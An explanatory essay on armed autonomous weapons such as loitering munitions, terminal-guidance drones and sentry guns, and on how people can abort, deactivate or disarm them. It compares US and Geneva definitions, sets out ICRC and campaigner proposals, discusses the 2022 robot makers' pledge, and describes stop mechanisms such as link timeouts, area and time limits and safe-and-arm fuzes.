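# Armed autonomous machines and the human ability to stop or disarm them

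## What an armed autonomous machine is and what it takes to stop one

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets by itself. Armed forces have long used such weapons to shoot down incoming missiles, and they are now adding similar functions to drones. The dispute is about what people can do when a machine goes wrong after they have sent it out. Some want to keep weapons off any machine that acts on its own, while others would keep the weapons and build in a dependable way to stop the machine. Several military powers regard armed autonomy as a necessity. A person's ability to intervene once the machine is running varies greatly from one weapon to the next.

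A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it hits a target. Before launching one built to attack air-defence radars, the crew loads a description of the target (the signals that certain kinds of radar give off), the boundaries of a search area and a time limit. Humans have the most control at this stage because the crew can decline to launch.

After launch, stopping the drone depends almost entirely on the radio link. If there is a working link, an operator can turn the drone round on its way out or fly it into an empty field. If there is no link, or an enemy is jamming it (drowning out the radio signals), the operator cannot intervene. Over the search area, the drone circles while its software compares incoming signals with the stored description. Some designs then need an operator's approval. In others, a match is enough to start the attack, and the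 person who launched the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains. The final dive lasts seconds. An operator with a video feed might still break it off if they see something wrong and the signal reaches the drone as it drops behind hills or buildings. If the warhead fails to explode on impact, somebody has to go and make it safe.

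### Who picks the target

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a certain model.

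So the radar-seeking munition is autonomous if its crew gave it only a type of radar to search for, but the same hardware may be semi-autonomous if they sent it after one radar they had already located. The Department also treats "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous, on the understanding that crews use them in ways that make the chosen target likely to be the only one in view when the seeker switches on.

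These definitions may change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a Thousand Cuts"), citing a Washington Post report, says no update had appeared by the end of September.

The other definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. It restricts or prohibits weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, with separate protocols for weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice one government can block a proposal that most others support. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty for about ten years, and in November 2026 the parties gave them two more years without deciding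 whether the result will be binding.

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 is a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). It characterises such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. Despite the word "lethal", it also counts if it only damages objects or injures people.

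Much of the Geneva draft overlaps with the American definition, and they differ mostly on borderline cases. The Department of Defense directive excludes mines, whereas the Geneva draft names no exclusions but leaves room to add some later. The directive also lists supervised weapons as autonomous. The Geneva draft doesn't mention override switches, but a supervised weapon seems to qualify anyway, because the machine still selects the target while a person watches. The American definition determines which weapons need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Geneva draft was a provisional basis for talks, and no part of it was final until everything was agreed.

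The American and Geneva definitions differ more deeply over the role of intention. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the military intends a weapon to do, while the Geneva wording moved towards capability. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, told delegates in September 2026 that the revised characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers' purpose, according to an unofficial automatic transcript from the United Nations. If a munition's software could pick its own targets but its owner used it only against targets chosen by an operator, the Geneva characterisation would cover it on the chair's reading, though it could arguably be called semi-autonomous under the American directive.

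The two were similar on target groups, though. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of objects and the machine picks within it, the weapon still falls under the characterisation. The Department draws nearly the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. The experts adopted their final report, which included a characterisation, by consensus on 4 September 2026, as In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

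Some analysts think that definitions built around a drone or a missile leave out the important part, the software. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. This matters for stopping a weapon as well as classifying it, because if many drones rely on the same faulty targeting software, grounding one leaves the fault in the others.

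### In, on and out of the loop

People in this field often describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks without effective human supervision. The American term "operator-supervised" corresponds to a human on the loop, and the Department counts such weapons as autonomous.

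Writers use these terms loosely, however. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, places a self-aiming rifle on the loop even though a human selects its target, which would make it semi-autonomous in the American scheme. The same entry gives a good reason not to rely too heavily on the labels. A commander can turn on a sentry gun that selects and fires at anything moving in an area, and can also turn it off. The entry concludes that this switch does not put a human on the loop, because the gun still selects and fires, and that the difference between the two categories is one of degree.

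Being in the loop means approving an attack. A pilot who picks a target and fires a homing missile is in the loop when firing, but may have no way to call the missile back.

In a revision of its targeting manual approved in April 2026, the Pentagon anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing present practice, while the passage in the manual is about the future.

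### Abort, deactivate, disarm, or never arm

Stopping a machine can mean aborting its attack, deactivating it or disarming it. Aborting calls off one attack already under way. A loitering munition that aborts pulls out of its dive, but it is still armed and may immediately resume searching. Deactivating switches off the deployed machine, or its ability to attack, by command. This can be enough for a machine on the ground, but an aircraft with its engine off comes down somewhere with a live warhead. Disarming makes the weapon unable to fire or explode, though a disarmed drone may well keep flying.

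Removing the weapon means never fitting one to a machine that acts on its own, or taking it off for good. It is the only one of these options that does not depend on the machine, the link or the operator when something goes wrong. The drawback is that the machine cannot do whatever the weapon was for. Some designs also include mechanisms that work without a command, such as a timer that destroys the weapon or makes it harmless. The Geneva draft treats these as a possible alternative to timely deactivation.

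### Five conditions for stopping a deployed machine

People can abort, deactivate or disarm a machine by command only if five conditions are all met. Someone must notice the fault, have time to act, have a working link to the machine, and have both the authority and the will to use it. The command must then take effect.

It is hard to notice when an armed autonomous machine is going wrong. The Department of Defense wants to avoid "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, or unacceptable collateral damage. The causes it lists include human error, bad code, jamming, decoys, cyber-attack and situations nobody anticipated. Several of these leave no obvious trace on a screen. For example, if a decoy or a civilian vehicle fits the stored description of a target, the operator sees an ordinary match.

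Stopping an armed autonomous machine also requires someone to monitor it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment. The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and they included tools other than weapons, so the figure is little more than a reason to ask about monitoring.

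The American definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A strict reading excludes any weapon that acts too fast for its operator to stop in time, even if it has an off switch. The communications link between operator and weapon can also fail because of enemy jamming, distance, terrain or a damaged antenna. Seawater blocks most radio signals, which is a constant problem for underwater machines.

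Stopping a machine also requires the authority and the will to do so. An operator may need a superior's permission, which takes time. Even with permission, a sailor who halts a defensive gun during an attack risks losing the ship if his or her judgement is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, also makes operators less likely to intervene.

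Finally, a command can arrive but have no effect because of damage, a software error or an intruder in the system. The Department requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions. It also requires a weapon to end any engagement it cannot complete within the intended time and area, or to get further input from an operator before continuing. Ending the engagement automatically does not depend on a person noticing the fault, but it catches only faults that breach those limits, so it would miss a wrong target inside the intended area.

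A US Senate panel approved a bill in 2026 that would put some of this into law. It would require supervision by operators, a method of intervening or terminating, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and adequate monitoring data, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. These provisions address whether the operator notices a problem, whether they have the means to intervene, and whether the machine obeys. They cannot guarantee that the operator will have enough time or will choose to act.

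If, hypothetically, each of the five conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold together about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Real conditions are not independent. Jamming, for example, can cut the video feed and the command link at once. If failures cluster in this way, all five conditions could hold together more than 59% of the time. But they can't hold together more often than the least reliable condition does, so improving the off switch won't help if the operator doesn't have enough time.

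### What exists, and what a person can still do

Air defences with automatic modes are the most familiar example. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, both allow human oversight. Crews can switch such a system off or hold its fire, but according to *Warfare*, a person's ability to monitor and react is far below the machine's. Because the crew is close to the controls, the difficulty is usually too little time to react rather than the communications link. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from its senior review when they defend bases or crewed vessels against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment, not people.

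Mines are at the other extreme. A sensor or pressure plate sets off the explosion, and once an ordinary mine is laid, nobody can send it a command. People have to sweep or clear it by hand or machine. Some types accept a remote command or go inert after a set period. It is arguable whether a pressure plate "identifies" a target, but an ordinary mine is one of the clearest examples of a weapon that its owner can no longer call off.

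Loitering munitions fall anywhere between these two. An operator with a live video link can abort the attack until the last seconds. Without a link, the munition resembles a flying mine that can operate only until its fuel or battery runs out.

Drones with terminal guidance are now common in Ukraine. This software steers the drone through the last part of its flight without the pilot. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that many of these drones steer themselves for the last 500 metres, a distance they cover in 18 seconds at 100 km/h. The pilot may still be able to break off the attack if the link survives, but the software is attractive partly because the drone can finish its attack after jamming has cut the link. The American directive classes this drone as semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target. Yet in those 18 seconds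 it can be harder to stop than a Phalanx, which is autonomous but has a crew ready to switch it off. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous is a separate question from whether anyone can stop it, so a rule about autonomy may do little to ensure that people can stop a weapon.

Armed ground robots range from vehicles that a soldier drives and fires by remote control to machines that can do some of the moving or aiming themselves. When a person fires the weapon remotely, they can stop the attack by not pulling the trigger. A robot that fires on its own is more like the sentry gun, and the operator depends on the off switch and the communications link to stop it. Ground robots have an advantage over aircraft because they can halt where they are when the link drops. But the weapon stays loaded, and if the robot no longer responds, someone has to walk up to it to disarm it. It is often impossible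 to tell from public information how much a human was involved in a given attack, whether by these robots or by the other weapons covered here.

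## The case for taking weapons off autonomous machines

The simplest answer to an armed machine that nobody can stop is not to arm it. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. A machine that picks and attacks targets by itself will sometimes attack the wrong thing.
2. People cannot be counted on to notice and stop it in time.
3. The serious harm comes from the weapon. An unarmed machine that made the same mistake would do far less damage.
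4. So the sure way to prevent the harm is to keep weapons and autonomy apart.

A risk that may seem acceptable for one launch of an armed autonomous machine can become serious over many launches. Wallach (2023), in *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*, an essay for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, calls AI systems "probability machines" that will at times act in ways nobody anticipated. He imagines a commander who launches an autonomous drone with a powerful munition, believing that it has an 87% chance of success and a 13% chance of failure. Unknown to the commander, there is also a 1% chance that the drone will escalate the fighting. If armed forces made 100 launches and each carried that 1% risk independently, the chance of at least one unintended escalation would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Wallach made up his figures to illustrate the argument, so they are not estimates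 of real error rates.

War also makes errors more likely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it points out that these weapons are less reliable in combat than in peacetime because an enemy will try to hack, spoof and deceive them.

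The claim that people cannot be counted on to intervene is more open to dispute. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) says that a commander who knew a machine might act unlawfully would often lack the communication link, time or specialist skill to prevent it. But the ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Mines are the obvious exception. How often supervisors react in time has to be judged from accidents and experiments.

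Blaming the weapon for the harm is mostly right, but a heavy unarmed vehicle can still run someone over, and an unarmed drone that mistakes a wedding party for a convoy could lead someone else to bomb the party. Removing a warship's defensive gun would keep the ship from mistakenly shooting down an airliner with it, but would also keep it from using the gun against a missile. The four steps show that removal would prevent one kind of harm. To justify removal, its supporters also have to argue that this harm outweighs whatever the weapon was protecting.

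### The same rule in machine safety

Engineers who design industrial machinery already follow a similar rule. ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on machinery safety, tells designers to assume that a hazard on a machine "will sooner or later lead to harm" if nobody takes protective measures (ISO 2010).

Designers then follow three steps in a fixed order. First, they try to eliminate the hazard, or at least reduce it, through the design itself. They might change the gap between two moving parts so that it cannot crush a hand, or limit how fast a heavy part can move. If this is not feasible or does not reduce the risk enough, they add guards and protective devices. Finally, they warn users about any remaining risk.

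A draft revision, ISO (2025), keeps this order because only the design step can eliminate a hazard. Features built into the machine are also likely to keep working, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be defeated", and users may ignore instructions. The draft groups emergency stops with guards and protective devices.

This carries over easily to an armed robot. Building it without a gun removes the hazard by design, a remote off switch is an emergency stop, and training the operator is a kind of warning. A designer who starts with the off switch, without first asking whether the robot needs a gun, has skipped a step.

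The comparison works less well for machines whose whole purpose is to be a weapon. ISO wrote its standard for machines that cause harm as a side effect, such as saws, which can be designed to cut wood without cutting fingers. A missile-defence gun that cannot destroy anything is no use to a navy. The 2010 standard ranks safety above a machine's ability to do its job, but it calls for the greatest *practicable* reduction in risk and still counts that ability as a factor. The rule fits a factory-inspection robot much better, because the robot can do everything its buyers want without a gun.

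The order of the steps could be useful even to a navy or an army, because the design step includes reducing a hazard as well as eliminating it. By that logic, a designer who has to keep the warhead should first ask whether it or the drone's fuel load could be smaller, and only then how to switch the warhead off.

### Taking off the weapon or taking back the decision

There are two ways to keep weapons and autonomy apart. If a tracked robot carries a machine gun and can drive, aim and fire by itself, its owners could remove the gun and use the robot to carry supplies. Or they could keep the gun and change the controls so that the robot drives itself but cannot fire until a person has chosen a target.

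Requiring a person to approve each shot makes a failure of the radio link safe for bystanders, because the robot cannot fire without approval. If a person can only veto shots or switch the robot off, it carries on firing when the link fails. But requiring approval also lets an enemy disable the weapon by jamming the link.

Removing a robot's gun is a more robust safeguard than requiring a person to approve each shot. A robot that needs approval still has its gun, its sensors and probably most of the software it would need to fire alone, so a software update might be enough to make it autonomous again. The person may also approve shots without much thought. To rearm a robot without a gun, somebody has to find a weapon, mount it and make it work.

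The robot makers who signed an open letter in 2022 chose to keep weapons off their robots, regardless of who controls them. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots are chiefly concerned with who decides to attack, so their proposals on autonomous weapons would not restrict an armed drone if a person really controlled each attack.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

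The ICRC has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 12 May 2021 (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*). It wants to prohibit two kinds and restrict the rest. The first is weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, such as a weapon whose machine-learning software can change how it behaves after activation. The second is weapons designed or used to attack people directly.

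The case against targeting people starts from the rule in international humanitarian law that the humans who plan and launch an attack must judge whether it is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know what will set it off, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that, when activating the weapon, the user must judge the lawfulness of every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. This is feasible only if the legal status of the possible targets is unlikely to change in the meantime.

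A person's legal status can change in seconds. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless, but to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. A white flag is also ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A civilian's protection can depend on motive, which a camera may not show. The ICRC notes that a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them for profit stays protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy can lose protection for as long as the theft lasts.

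The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. That leaves open rare cases where the risk is small, but the ICRC's proposed ban would cover those too. The ICRC also has reasons beyond combat for the ban. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it warns that police forces might adopt such weapons, and that armed groups, criminals or terrorists might obtain them.

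The ICRC would limit autonomous attacks on objects to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location, use or intended use. A hotel is a lawful target while troops are staying in it, and so is a bus while it carries soldiers to the front, but the bus may be carrying commuters again by the time the weapon finds it. A tank's status doesn't change in this way, and a tank is also harder to confuse with a civilian object than a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed.

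The August 2026 working paper turns both ideas into treaty language for the experts' draft. It would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used so as to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target description represents people. The quoted phrase closely matches the usual description of an anti-personnel mine. A second insertion would restrict use to military objectives by nature, a limit that was in the December 2025 rolling text but not in the July 2026 draft report. The ICRC said that leaving out both provisions significantly undermined the draft, though it still considered the text a strong enough basis for negotiations.

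The proposed ban depends on what sets the weapon off, regardless of who dies. An autonomous munition that recognises tanks could still attack one with four people inside if it met the other rules.

Those other rules bring the ICRC closer to supporters of a stop mechanism than its call for a ban might suggest. The ICRC would limit how long a permitted weapon operates, over what area and for how many strikes, and would keep it away from civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that is impossible, the ICRC wants an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a backup that deactivates the weapon once it has served its purpose. So for weapons that attack objects, the ICRC accepts that people may sometimes fail to stop a mistake, and tries to ensure that few civilians are nearby when that happens.

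### From a total ban to a partial one

Human Rights Watch used to ask for much more. In 2016, with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it called for a complete ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks".

Critics replied that such weapons might be acceptable in narrow circumstances, such as attacking an isolated military target in a desert or under the sea, or intercepting rockets. Human Rights Watch argued that once a weapon is in the stockpile, its use rarely stays within the scenario that justified it. It cited cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Defenders of cluster munitions had also talked about lone targets in empty deserts, but armed forces then used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003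 and Lebanon in 2006.

This is also a good argument against the ICRC's limits, which depend on armed forces restricting a weapon to its safe uses. The ICRC finds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, usually with no civilians present, which suggests that a narrow role can last. But it also warns that states are now widening the range of targets and situations.

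By November 2026, Human Rights Watch's position was close to the ICRC's. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit certain autonomous weapons and regulate others. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons and for rules on meaningful human control. The coalition counts 130 countries in favour of some kind of binding instrument, but complains that governments have not dealt with anti-personnel weapons in the Geneva text. A government that supports a treaty therefore may not support taking weapons off autonomous machines, even in the partial form that the campaigners now want.

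Some of the campaigners' objections would remain even if every stop command worked. In 2016 Human Rights Watch argued that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully, usually nobody would be answerable. The commander and the programmer would not have ordered that attack and might not have foreseen it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. The organisation also thought that letting a machine make life-and-death decisions crossed a moral line. A machine could kill someone when nobody had a reason to stop it, and no person would have chosen that death. People who hold this view therefore want humans to make the decision.

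### The robot makers' pledge

Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the dog-like robot Spot, and five other robot makers published their open letter on 6 October 2022. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics (Axios, *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022). Viral videos had shown people strapping guns to commercially available robots. Some of those robots came from the signatories (Crowe, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, 2022), and Spot was one of them (Contreras, *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*, 2022).

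The six companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review how customers intend to use the robots "when possible", and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* gives the full text.

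The pledge goes further than the argument for separating weapons from autonomy in that it also covers robots that a person operates remotely, so a signatory could not fit a gun to a robot even if a soldier pulled the trigger every time. The companies' reasons were also different. They worried about untrustworthy people misusing the robots and about the public losing trust in the technology, not about machines making mistakes.

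The pledge is narrow in other respects. It applies to general-purpose robots, so read literally, it would allow a signatory to design a separate machine purely as a weapon, as long as that machine did not reuse the company's robotics software. The companies added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The promise makes no exception for government customers, so the companies were probably declining to criticise armed drones and other weapons that states already have. The letter also does not prevent an army from buying an unarmed robot for scouting or carrying loads.

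The letter does not bind buyers, who did not sign it, and the companies set out no penalty for breaking the promise and no way for outsiders to check on it. Any obligation on a buyer has to come from the terms of sale. Seitz reported in *Boston Dynamics, which makes a robot dog you can put a gun* that the company had prohibited customers from arming its robots before the letter. In a statement carried by RoboticsTomorrow's *Boston Dynamics and Others Pledge not to Weaponize Robots in Open Letter* (2022), the company said it works with customers before and after a sale to make sure they understand its policies and terms. These terms may well deter a factory or a police department that wants to keep buying robots and getting them serviced. They would do much less to deter somebody who bought one second-hand, and Spot turned up in the videos despite the policy.

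Boston Dynamics seemed to recognise this. Its chief executive, Robert Playter, told Axios in response to the home-made weapons that "we need policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing" the technology. In the letter, the companies also conceded that their commitment was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

The pledge also does not bind companies that never signed it. An update dated 1 December on Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) describes a video of a drone dropping off a robot dog with a machine gun on its back. The update attributes the robot to an unnamed Chinese company, so the video is not evidence that any of the six signatories broke the pledge. But armed robot dogs could become common even if all six kept it, because other companies could make them.

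### Mines, missiles and the trouble with "unstoppable"

A good objection to the whole argument is that it would also condemn most of the weapons armed forces already own. Nobody can call back a bullet, an artillery shell, an ordinary mine or many kinds of guided missile, and all of these sometimes hit the wrong target.

Supporters of removal can accept the comparison with mines. The ICRC regards mines triggered by their victims as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and governments have been restricting them for more than a century. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them. Governments agreed restrictions on landmines in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long some mines could stay active. Most then decided these restrictions were not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines.

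Governments first tried safeguards on mines, but most found the safeguards inadequate and moved to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ban did not cover anti-vehicle mines, and some military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines. The ban is therefore a better precedent for the ICRC's distinction between people and objects than for removing weapons from every autonomous machine.

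The person who fires a guided missile has usually chosen a particular target and can judge whether to attack it there and then. The missile may miss, but somebody decided on that attack. With an autonomous weapon, nobody has considered the particular truck or person it ends up hitting. The ICRC therefore excludes weapons that merely lock on to a predefined target from its definition of autonomous weapons.

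I think this reply works, but it changes the argument.

The main objection to autonomous weapons is now that nobody chooses the target. Being unable to stop such a weapon matters because stopping it would have been the last chance for somebody to choose.

The line between the two kinds of weapon is also blurry. A missile that flies for several minutes may arrive just after a bus has pulled up beside its target. An unexpected change like that is much less likely when an autonomous munition is released for two minutes over a patch of sea with a single warship in it. In both cases, the risk depends on how much can change between the last human judgement and the explosion, which depends on the time, the area and who else is nearby. The ICRC's limits on duration, area and the presence of civilians address these factors. But anyone who accepts the missile for this reason should probably accept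 a tightly limited autonomous weapon too, so the reply supports restrictions more than a total ban.

Returning the decision to a person may not be enough, as Ukraine's drones with terminal guidance show. The pilot chooses the target, so the drone is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition. But if a child runs into view in the final seconds and the link is down, the pilot can do nothing. Removing the warhead would prevent the child's death, but the ICRC's proposals do not cover such a drone.

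## The case for keeping the weapons and building in a way to stop them

Many governments would rather keep weapons on autonomous machines and build in a way to stop them. They would confine each machine to a limited job and give someone the means to call it off. If nobody can contact the machine, an internal mechanism should end its mission or make it harmless.

The main argument for building in a way to stop these weapons is that a judgement made at launch can go out of date. A commander might send a munition to attack a radar on an empty hill, only for refugees to stop beside it to rest twenty minutes later. The attack would then be wrong, even though the commander judged correctly at launch. Norway's delegate made this argument in legal terms in Geneva in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript.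 Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, demands constant care to spare civilians. Norway took this to mean that people must reassess an attack as circumstances change and be able to apply their new judgement to the weapon.

The same article requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander who can't stop the weapon can't do that. Pakistan's delegate described this as the difference between care and capacity, which means being able to act. If the rules require only care, a diligent commander has satisfied them even if the weapon was uncontrollable from the moment it left.

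This argument has a gap, because the duty to cancel begins only when the problem becomes apparent. If the munition sends back no video, the commander may never find out about the refugees. Herrmann's general work on design, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), treats reviewing what a system is doing and intervening in it as inseparable. By that standard, an off switch is not enough unless the commander can also observe what the weapon is doing.

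Supporters of the middle position therefore combine the operator's commands with limits and devices that work without an operator, so that if one safeguard fails, another may still work.

### Commands from an operator

An operator aborts an attack by sending a coded message. The drone's receiver checks that the code is genuine and passes the order to the flight software, which drops the target, pulls the drone up and usually sends it back to its waiting pattern. AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, advertises a "wave-off" feature of this kind on its Switchblade loitering munition. Without the check on the code, an enemy could forge the message and call off every attack.

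Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. A diving drone reaches it when the time left before impact is shorter than the time needed to notice a problem, decide, send the order and pull up. If a dive takes six seconds and those steps take four, the operator can respond only to what happens in the first two.

Finland added that an autonomous weapon's onboard software can abort at any point of the authorised operation. A drone one metre above its target is too close for that, but the software can certainly react after it is too late for a person to do so. However, it can abort only for reasons it can recognise. If it has misclassified a bus as an army truck, it will probably repeat the error unless a second sensor or a separate program checks the identification.

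A deactivation command travels by the same route but affects the whole machine. It might cut power to the firing circuit or block the targeting software until someone re-enables it. Herrmann distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a process completely, from milder interventions that allow it to resume. A driver whose car is parking itself could pause it while preschoolers walk past, take over the steering, or make the car turn sooner to avoid a tree's roots. The operator of an armed drone could similarly hold its fire while an ambulance passes, fly it by hand, or shrink its search area. Operators may be quicker to use these interventions than to shut down a weapon they need.

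In Herrmann's scheme, an intervention expires after a set time or event, so that the system returns to normal even if the user forgets to reset it. This expiry would be dangerous in a weapon. If a drone operator pauses attacks and then gets distracted, the weapon should stay paused.

Designers can also make the machine attack only while it receives a steady stream of permission messages, rather than until it receives an order to stop. If the operator's station sends one message every second and the machine disables its weapon after missing five in a row, the weapon is disabled about five seconds after the link fails, even if nobody notices the failure. The drawback is that an enemy can disarm the machine by jamming the link, just as with a weapon that needs approval for each shot. An army facing heavy jamming will be reluctant to accept this, while a police force or a peacetime border guard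 might accept it readily.

### When the link drops

A machine that loses its link will do what its designers programmed it to do, which might be to carry on, circle while it waits for the signal, return to base, land or destroy itself. Designers can combine these options. For example, a drone could circle for two minutes, fly to an empty disposal area if the signal does not return, and destroy itself there before its battery runs out.

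Each of these can go wrong. A drone flying home may lead the enemy to its crew, and one that comes down immediately may leave a live warhead in a town. If the jamming also affects satellite navigation, the drone may be unable to find the disposal area.

Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, if communications fail or deteriorate, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle may attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This prevents a remotely operated weapon from accidentally becoming autonomous, but does not protect a person who walks up to the chosen target after the link has failed.

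### Limits set before launch

A crew can also confine the machine by loading area and time limits before launch. The onboard computer repeatedly checks the machine's position and clock against these limits. It turns the machine back at the boundary and blocks any further attack once the deadline arrives. Neither limit needs a radio link, but an area limit needs reliable navigation.

A made-up example shows how much a time limit can help. Suppose a munition examines 30 civilian vehicles an hour and has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a target, independently of the rest. If it searches for four hours, it will examine up to 120 vehicles, and the chance of at least one false match is about 70% (1 − 0.99^120). If it searches for half an hour, it will examine up to 15, and the chance falls to about 14%. The shorter limit reduces the risk without any improvement in the software, but it also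 leaves less time to find the real target.

A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed. Norway wanted a weapon to need some form of reauthorisation after a certain number of engagements. This makes no difference to a loitering munition, which can attack only once, but it could matter a great deal for an armed vehicle with a full magazine. The number would have to suit the job, because a missile-defence gun could not stop for reauthorisation after two shots.

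Governments have accepted similar limits for some time. In their 2023 report, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the Geneva experts asked states to limit target types and the duration and scope of operations. A limit on the number of attacks was more contentious. The chair left it out of the revised text in September 2026, which Denmark welcomed, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

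These limits protect people only if the machine cannot change them. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. In September, Israel proposed prohibiting only modifications that would violate international humanitarian law, because lawful updates might occur within preset constraints. Israel's wording would apparently allow a drone to extend its own search area if the extension was lawful. A commander who had approved an attack in one valley might then be responsible for an attack in the next.

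### Making the warhead safe

Turning off a drone's engine or targeting software doesn't make its explosives safe. Other devices do that, beginning with the safe-and-arm device that most modern munitions already contain.

In a typical mechanical fuze, a barrier separates the sensitive detonator from the main charge, or a rotor holds the detonator out of line with it, so the main charge does not explode if the detonator goes off by accident. The force of launch releases one lock. A second lock opens only after another sign of flight, such as airflow or a certain time after launch. The barrier then moves aside, or the rotor turns the detonator into line, and the weapon is armed. Because arming requires both signs, dropping a crate of munitions should not arm them.

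Arming devices protect the crew more than anyone near the target, because many mechanical ones cannot return to a safe state once they have armed. Some electronic versions store the energy for detonation in a capacitor, and draining it can make the weapon safe again. Designers could build a drone that charges the capacitor only on its final approach and drains it if the operator aborts.

Other built-in mechanisms stop weapons that nobody can reach. Self-destruction blows the munition up, usually when a timer runs out. This leaves less for a clearance team to find but may kill anyone nearby. Self-neutralisation makes the munition inoperable without destroying it. Self-deactivation occurs when an essential component, typically a battery, runs out.

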